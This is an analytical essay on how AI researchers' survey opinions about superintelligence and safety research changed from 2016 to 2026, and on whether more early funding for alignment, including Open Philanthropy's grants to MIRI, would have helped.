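Etzioni did his own poll in March 2016. AAAI sent it for him to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, and 80 of them (41%) answered, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The only question was when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", which it defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field:

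- in the next 10 years: nobody
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%
- never: 25%

Etzioni published the results that September in an article arguing that most experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted the fellows who chose "more than 25 years", including Russell, as agreeing with him. Russell and Dafoe objected that the poll had no question about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom's survey did. More than half of the highly cited authors who replied to that survey, at least 15 people, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

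In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he still differed with Dafoe and Russell on many details, but did not defend his reading of the poll. They were right about the poll, because a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't show how worried the forecaster is. Someone who expects it in 40 years can still be very worried. Only the 20 fellows who answered "never" clearly had no reason to worry about superintelligence.

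### The survey of 2016

Unlike those two polls, the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked whether anyone should work on the problem. In May and June 2016, the team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, which reduced self-selection by people with strong views.

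Grace and colleagues showed some respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument that with very advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem now. In a separate question, they asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it did at the time.

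| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Russell's problem important? | 30% no | 31% moderately | 39% important, or among the most important in the field |
| Is it valuable to work on now, compared with other problems in AI? | 63% less | 28% equally | 8% more |
| Should society prioritise safety research? | 11% less | 41% about the same | 47% more |

The second row is the best evidence that researchers thought the work was premature. Most accepted that the problem was at least moderately important but thought that other problems were a better use of time in 2016. Some may have thought this because the problem seemed hard, not because it was too early to work on it. But only a third thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and a quarter thought it was easier.

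The third row is weaker evidence of support for alignment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do. According to a 2024 preprint of the paper, respondents saw examples that included both long-term existential risk and formal verification, so someone who wanted safer self-driving cars could have answered "more". Only 167 people answered this question in 2016.

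The respondents were similar to other authors in most ways, but somewhat more junior. Non-respondents had been in the field for 11 years on average, compared with nine for respondents, and had about 65% more citations. The survey also received funding from FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy, which all wanted more attention for AI risk, although Grace and colleagues published many results that did not help that cause.

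### Rejection, indifference or quiet sympathy?

Few of these researchers rejected the subject outright. Only 11% told Grace and colleagues that Russell's argument did not point at a real problem, and the same share wanted society to give safety research less priority. Etzioni's poll suggests more scepticism among senior people, though still only from a quarter of respondents.

Karnofsky's 25 confidential conversations in early 2016 support the same conclusion. His team made a particular effort to find sceptics and critics, but met only "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers. Even if all ten researchers it asked but did not talk to were strong sceptics, the total would be about 12 out of 35, or a third. Most of the others it talked to were supportive but had thought little about the subject. Their support also committed them to nothing, and a researcher has reason to be agreeable to someone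 who gives out grants.

The survey's respondents had thought about the future of AI a little more. About 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, and a third said they had thought about it little or very little. These figures don't show how many had thought about how to control such AI.

Several times as many AI researchers seem to have sympathized with alignment research as worked on it. If the 8% of respondents who thought Russell's problem more valuable than others were typical of all 1,634 authors, about 137 people at two conferences alone would have held that view. About 20 people were doing technical alignment research at the end of 2016. The estimate is rough, because only a few respondents gave this answer, and some of them may have lacked the right skills or preferred their own subject. Others may have kept quiet because of the taboo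 or their careers.

Most researchers are best described as indifferent. They thought the problem was real but that someone else could work on it later, which is close to what Ng said about the committees. Many probably did not hold these opinions strongly. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the later surveys reports that in 2023, people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not inflate the result, but it also means that many respondents were estimating something they had hardly considered. Such estimates can depend heavily on wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

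### How opinion changed

Later surveys repeated the question about priority, or asked one like it.

| Survey | Replies | Want safety research to have more priority | Year with a 50% chance of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 47% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | 68% | not comparable |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 68% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 70% | 2047 |
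| 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | no figure | 2042 |

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports the 2019 survey, warns that part of the increase since 2016 may be due to a different definition of AI safety. But the 2022 survey used the 2016 definition and got the same 68%. It closed in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, so most of the change in opinion came before the public excitement about chatbots. It also came before researchers changed their forecasts much, since the date by which they expected human-level AI was only a year earlier in 2022 than in 2016.

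Respondents in 2023 also took Russell's problem more seriously. The share who rated it very important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems, even though they now expected human-level AI in 24 years instead of 45. So a distant date can't have been the only reason many people preferred other work.

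In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a quarter of respondents still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Since 70% wanted more safety research, some respondents must have held both views.

The newest survey in the series dates from December 2024, but its results only came out in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian report on it, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), says the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, the organisers analysed 1,580 replies. They think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

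An October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers is more recent but less reliable. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping this development.

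### The forecasts in late 2026

The 2016 forecasts about mathematics now look much too late. Respondents expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for American undergraduates, in about 2050. They expected it to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals without help in about 2059. In 2023, researchers still thought AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal the next year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

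The respondents of 2016 were too optimistic about some other tasks. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in 2023 researchers still placed this in the future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared new forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and 15 had later dates. So the 2016 respondents misjudged which abilities would come first, rather than being biased towards late dates in general.

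Nobody in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. By the end of March 2026, no AI was much smarter than the best people in practically every field. Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years looks much worse. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said that artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined it as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a lower standard than superintelligence.

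AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people does not exist yet either, so it is too early to judge the main forecast of 2016. Between the surveys of 2016 and 2024, the expected date moved 19 years closer, to 2042. If such AI does arrive then, researchers who started on alignment in 2015 will have had 27 years to work on it, compared with 19 for those who waited until 2023, when the forecasts fell sharply.

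## Would more people and money have helped?

Most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought their time was better spent on other problems in AI than on alignment. But many effective altruists thought that because so few people worked on alignment, one more would make an unusually large difference.

### The case for small fields

According to the wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013, while GiveWell was starting what became Open Philanthropy. It rates a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, solvability and neglectedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford on setting priorities, wrote the version that multiplies the three factors together, and 80,000 Hours then used it.

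Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves harder ones for whoever comes later. Cotton-Barratt proposed a rule for how quickly returns fall. In a field made up of many separate problems, he argued, the good done rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. If *B* is the good done and *R* is spending, then:

- total good: *B* = *k* × ln *R* + a constant
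- value of one more dollar: *k* ÷ *R*

Here *k* combines the problem's importance and tractability. Every doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of the money.

The AI safety field spent about $3.28 million in 2015. Another $1 million would have raised that by 30%, whereas it would raise spending in a $100 million field by 1%. If *k* is the same for both fields, the gains are:

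- small field: *k* × ln(4.28 ÷ 3.28) ≈ 0.266*k*
- large field: *k* × ln(101 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.010*k*

The same million does about 27 times as much good in the small field.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence came mostly from mature fields. For example, spending on drug research in the United States has grown exponentially, while the number of newly approved drugs has grown roughly in a straight line, as a logarithm predicts. He expected the rule to break down at the very start of a field, and cited a study that found a relationship closer to a square root in young fields. If both fields in the example followed a square root, the small one's advantage would shrink from 27 times to about five. Five may be more accurate for alignment, which was a very young field in 2015, but the study used a rough measure of progress, the number of first-rate contributors.

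### When a small field is not a bargain

All of this assumes that *k* is the same across problems, and it may not be. Ageing is a huge problem that few institutes work on directly, but 80,000 Hours points out that this is partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. *R* also depends on how people define the problem. If donors count only the money spent on MIRI's mathematical agenda, *R* is smaller, but they must then count only the good that solving that agenda would do.

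Partial progress may also be worthless. *Against neglectedness* gives "friendly AI" as a possible example, since a system that is almost aligned might still cause a catastrophe. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work and nothing short of it helps, the first and last hours are equally valuable, so an hour of work is worth no more in a small field than in a large one. The essay adds that early groundwork can make later work more productive, in which case returns rise for a while.

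This objection is weaker when nobody knows how much work is needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving alignment will take between $1 million and $10 billion, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. Raising total spending from $1 million to $10 million then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. So does raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion, which costs a thousand times as much. Cotton-Barratt had argued for similar reasons that expected returns on a single problem of unknown difficulty are often roughly logarithmic. But the argument assumes that a cheap solution is reasonably likely. Someone sure that alignment needs at least $1 billion would see almost no value in the first few million, unless that money attracted the rest.

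A field can also be small because informed people have looked at it and found it unpromising. Karnofsky wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* that he believed something like this about AI risk until about 2012. He assumed that computer scientists had strong arguments against MIRI's concerns and weren't bothering to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked in AI told him about colleagues who were uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no concrete reasons for dismissing it. He then expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and was surprised by its reception. By 2015 he worried that all the publicity meant the problem was no longer neglected.

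His experience is some evidence that no decisive objection was keeping the field small. But donors can only fund particular research, and his experience is little help in judging whether any of it was worth funding.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy added roughly $1.2 million to FLI's grant competition, which made room for perhaps eight more projects. This is the closest thing to a real test of what an extra million dollars would have done. But only about a quarter of FLI's awards were for technical work on highly capable AI, so if the extra eight projects were typical, about two of them were for such work. A 30% increase in money could therefore mean a much smaller increase in alignment research.

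In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, written in December 2015 just after he joined MIRI, Andrew Critch said that most academics decide what to study and then look for a grant that fits. He feared that the new money would pay for research that was going to happen anyway. He thought almost nobody outside MIRI was looking for new safety problems rather than proposing solutions to known ones, and that MIRI therefore had to grow along with the field. He was raising money for his employer, but Open Philanthropy later shared his worry about relabelled research.

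### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered whether MIRI should grow, and its review is the best-documented attempt to judge what more money would have achieved. It asked MIRI to favour newer staff when choosing its five papers and results, because their work would better show what the next recruit might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have co-written, since he was one of its four technical advisers, along with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt.

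Two advisers read each of the four written papers, alongside the eight outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, MIRI's framework for reasoning about unfinished calculations. MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the work.

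Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers thought a student with a supervisor would do much better. They generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

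If a graduate student cost about $60,000 a year, the reviewed work was worth between $60,000 and $180,000. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. The comparison is harsh because MIRI produced more than these five results and spent some of the money on administration and fundraising. Still, it suggests that another $1 million for the same kind of work would have bought much less than a 30% increase in spending implies.

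Open Philanthropy settled on a $500,000 grant to MIRI, though it said it could have made a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. One reason it gave anything was that the work was neglected. Ordinary research funders were unlikely to support it, so a donor's money would have made a large difference if the work turned out to be better than it looked. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Part of the grant rewarded MIRI for describing the alignment problem in depth when almost nobody else did, and part compensated its staff for the time they had spent on the review.

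### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Nate Soares sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of what the outside reviewers would think. His forecasts appear in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / middling / good | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof about self-trust | 25% / 65% / 10% | Good: technically impressive |
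| Probabilities that respect logical rules | 20% / 60% / 20% | Middling: one reviewer unexcited, the other "not extremely impressed" |
| Probabilities that respect observed patterns | 35% / 57% / 8% | Bad: one found gaps in the proofs, the other thought it added very little |
| Unfinished draft on approximate prediction | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

He correctly predicted that the reviewers would mostly be unimpressed, but he was wrong about the computer-checked proof. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found gaps but thought they could probably be fixed, and MIRI published clarifications.

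Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that neither paper on probabilities was very compelling by itself, and that they were interesting because their methods conflicted. Work on that conflict had led to logical induction, which no outside reviewer had seen. The review therefore probably underrated MIRI's best work of the period.

One adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of the research he would rather see. Q-learning, the standard learning method, tends to overestimate how good its options are. Double Q-learning corrects this, and it had improved the performance of modern systems. Soares replied that this was good research, but that the machine learning community was well placed to do it without MIRI. He preferred problems that did not suit existing methods, and said MIRI's most interesting results came from picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

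This is the neglectedness argument applied to single research questions, and it has the same weakness, since other people may have ignored a question because working on it would achieve little. Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to align a system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about how easily basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. He was more pessimistic than they were about the first and more optimistic about the second.

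Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different standard in an email that Soares included with his comments. He wrote that progress in AI safety at that stage mostly meant clearer concepts. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for an off switch had failed completely, but anyone who had studied it knew about a mistake they might otherwise have made. Yudkowsky expected useful solutions to have simple cores that would look obvious afterwards. If he was right, reviewers who look for difficult mathematics will underrate the best work. But outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether a simple idea is deep or trivial.

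Cotton-Barratt, who decided to donate to MIRI after reading the review, thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair. He thought much of the value lay in stating the problems precisely, and that the solutions might not be technically hard after that. He also thought it was easier to make quick progress in an established field than to lay the foundations of a new one. He could believe that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, but the wording suggested a much lower standard. He was not convinced that MIRI's agenda was the right one, but he donated to support a variety of approaches at a time when others were attracting more money.

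### The grant of 2017

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and close to the amount it had rejected. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI.

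Taken together, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", which is a much weaker claim than that the research was probably valuable. One favourable review is also weak evidence, particularly from someone already interested in AI safety. The second grant does show how uncertain the first judgement had been. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750.

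### Early work or late work?

The 30% figure compares an extra $1 million with one year's spending, but the field had until smarter-than-human AI arrived to solve the problem, and by then it would have received far more money. By Farquhar's estimates and forecast, the field spent about $22 million between 2014 and 2017, so an extra $1 million in 2015 was less than 5% of the four-year total. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for such future effort. If the work would have been just as useful later, the field's small size in 2015 hardly matters.

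Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early work is still better, other things being equal, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of advanced AI in ten years, by which time the field will have spent $50 million, and a 90% chance of it in 40 years, by which time it will have spent $5 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra $1 million is worth:

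- if AI comes early: 0.1 × (1 ÷ 50) = 0.002
- if AI comes late: 0.9 × (1 ÷ 5,000) = 0.00018

The unlikely early case accounts for over 90% of the value, because there would be no time to make up for a slow start. Cotton-Barratt thought people might be investing too little in preparing for it.

The strongest reason to wait is that people working later know more. They also have better tools, and real systems on which to test their ideas. The Future of Life Institute gave Cotton-Barratt $119,670 to study the trade-off between working now and waiting. Its summary, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, describes the problem as "near-sightedness", meaning that researchers are better at answering questions that are close at hand. It also says that superintelligent systems would probably not have the architectures of 2015.

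Near-sightedness is a bigger problem for early technical results than for early efforts to build a field. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* points out that early work can create lasting skills or increase the amount of work that people do later. For example, someone who spends 2015 persuading two students to work on alignment for ten years has added 20 years of research, if the students would otherwise have done something else. Money is different, because a donor can invest it and spend it later. Even so, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a more recent model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, favours spending more now.

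Karnofsky's reasons for acting in 2016 were similar. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation about AI risk, and he still thought the work might be futile. But he wrote for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project that foundations are well suited to supporting a field steadily while it grows, and that more people with the right training would be useful even if their first results were not. He thought the best way to build the field was to support people doing good and plausibly useful work.

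### What the early work led to

The leading AI systems of 2026 are deep networks, the case in which the advisers thought MIRI's older agenda would be least useful. Soares hoped that basic research might change which kind of advanced AI came first, but that has not happened. MIRI had only a handful of researchers, so this does not prove that a much larger effort would have failed. But agent foundations has supplied few of the alignment methods now in use, and nothing suggests that four to six more people at MIRI would have changed that.

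The work on the off switch did better by Yudkowsky's standard. Within about two years of "Corrigibility", both Russell's group and the pair of Orseau and Armstrong had published other approaches to the problem. None of them solved it completely, but researchers now had a precise statement of what a solution would require, which three or four people had produced at very little cost.

Learning from human preferences proved the most useful in practice, and two of the researchers behind it had earlier worked on theory with MIRI. Christiano wrote a paper on the foundations of game theory with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor in 2015, and Jan Leike wrote another with them in 2016. Christiano and Leike then co-wrote the 2017 paper that made preference learning work with deep networks. That paper didn't depend on either of the earlier ones, and both men might have worked on alignment without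 MIRI. Still, the early papers may have helped by involving researchers who later did more practical work, and a funder who judged the papers only by their theorems would have missed that possible benefit.

More money alone would probably not have produced that result much sooner. The human feedback was cheap, and the method needed game-playing agents that DeepMind had only recently developed. The field lacked people who knew deep learning and wanted to work on alignment. A few more of them in 2015 might have brought the result forward by a year or so.

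People disagree about whether developing preference learning a year earlier would have made the world safer. If Critch was right that it mainly lets companies release products sooner, the main effect would have been to bring those products out a year earlier.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update put policy and public communication first because its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent disaster. They were judging the speed of the whole field, and did not conclude that the mathematics of 2015 was mistaken. If they are right that time is the main problem, the slow start did harm, but only if more researchers in 2015 would have found an approach that worked.
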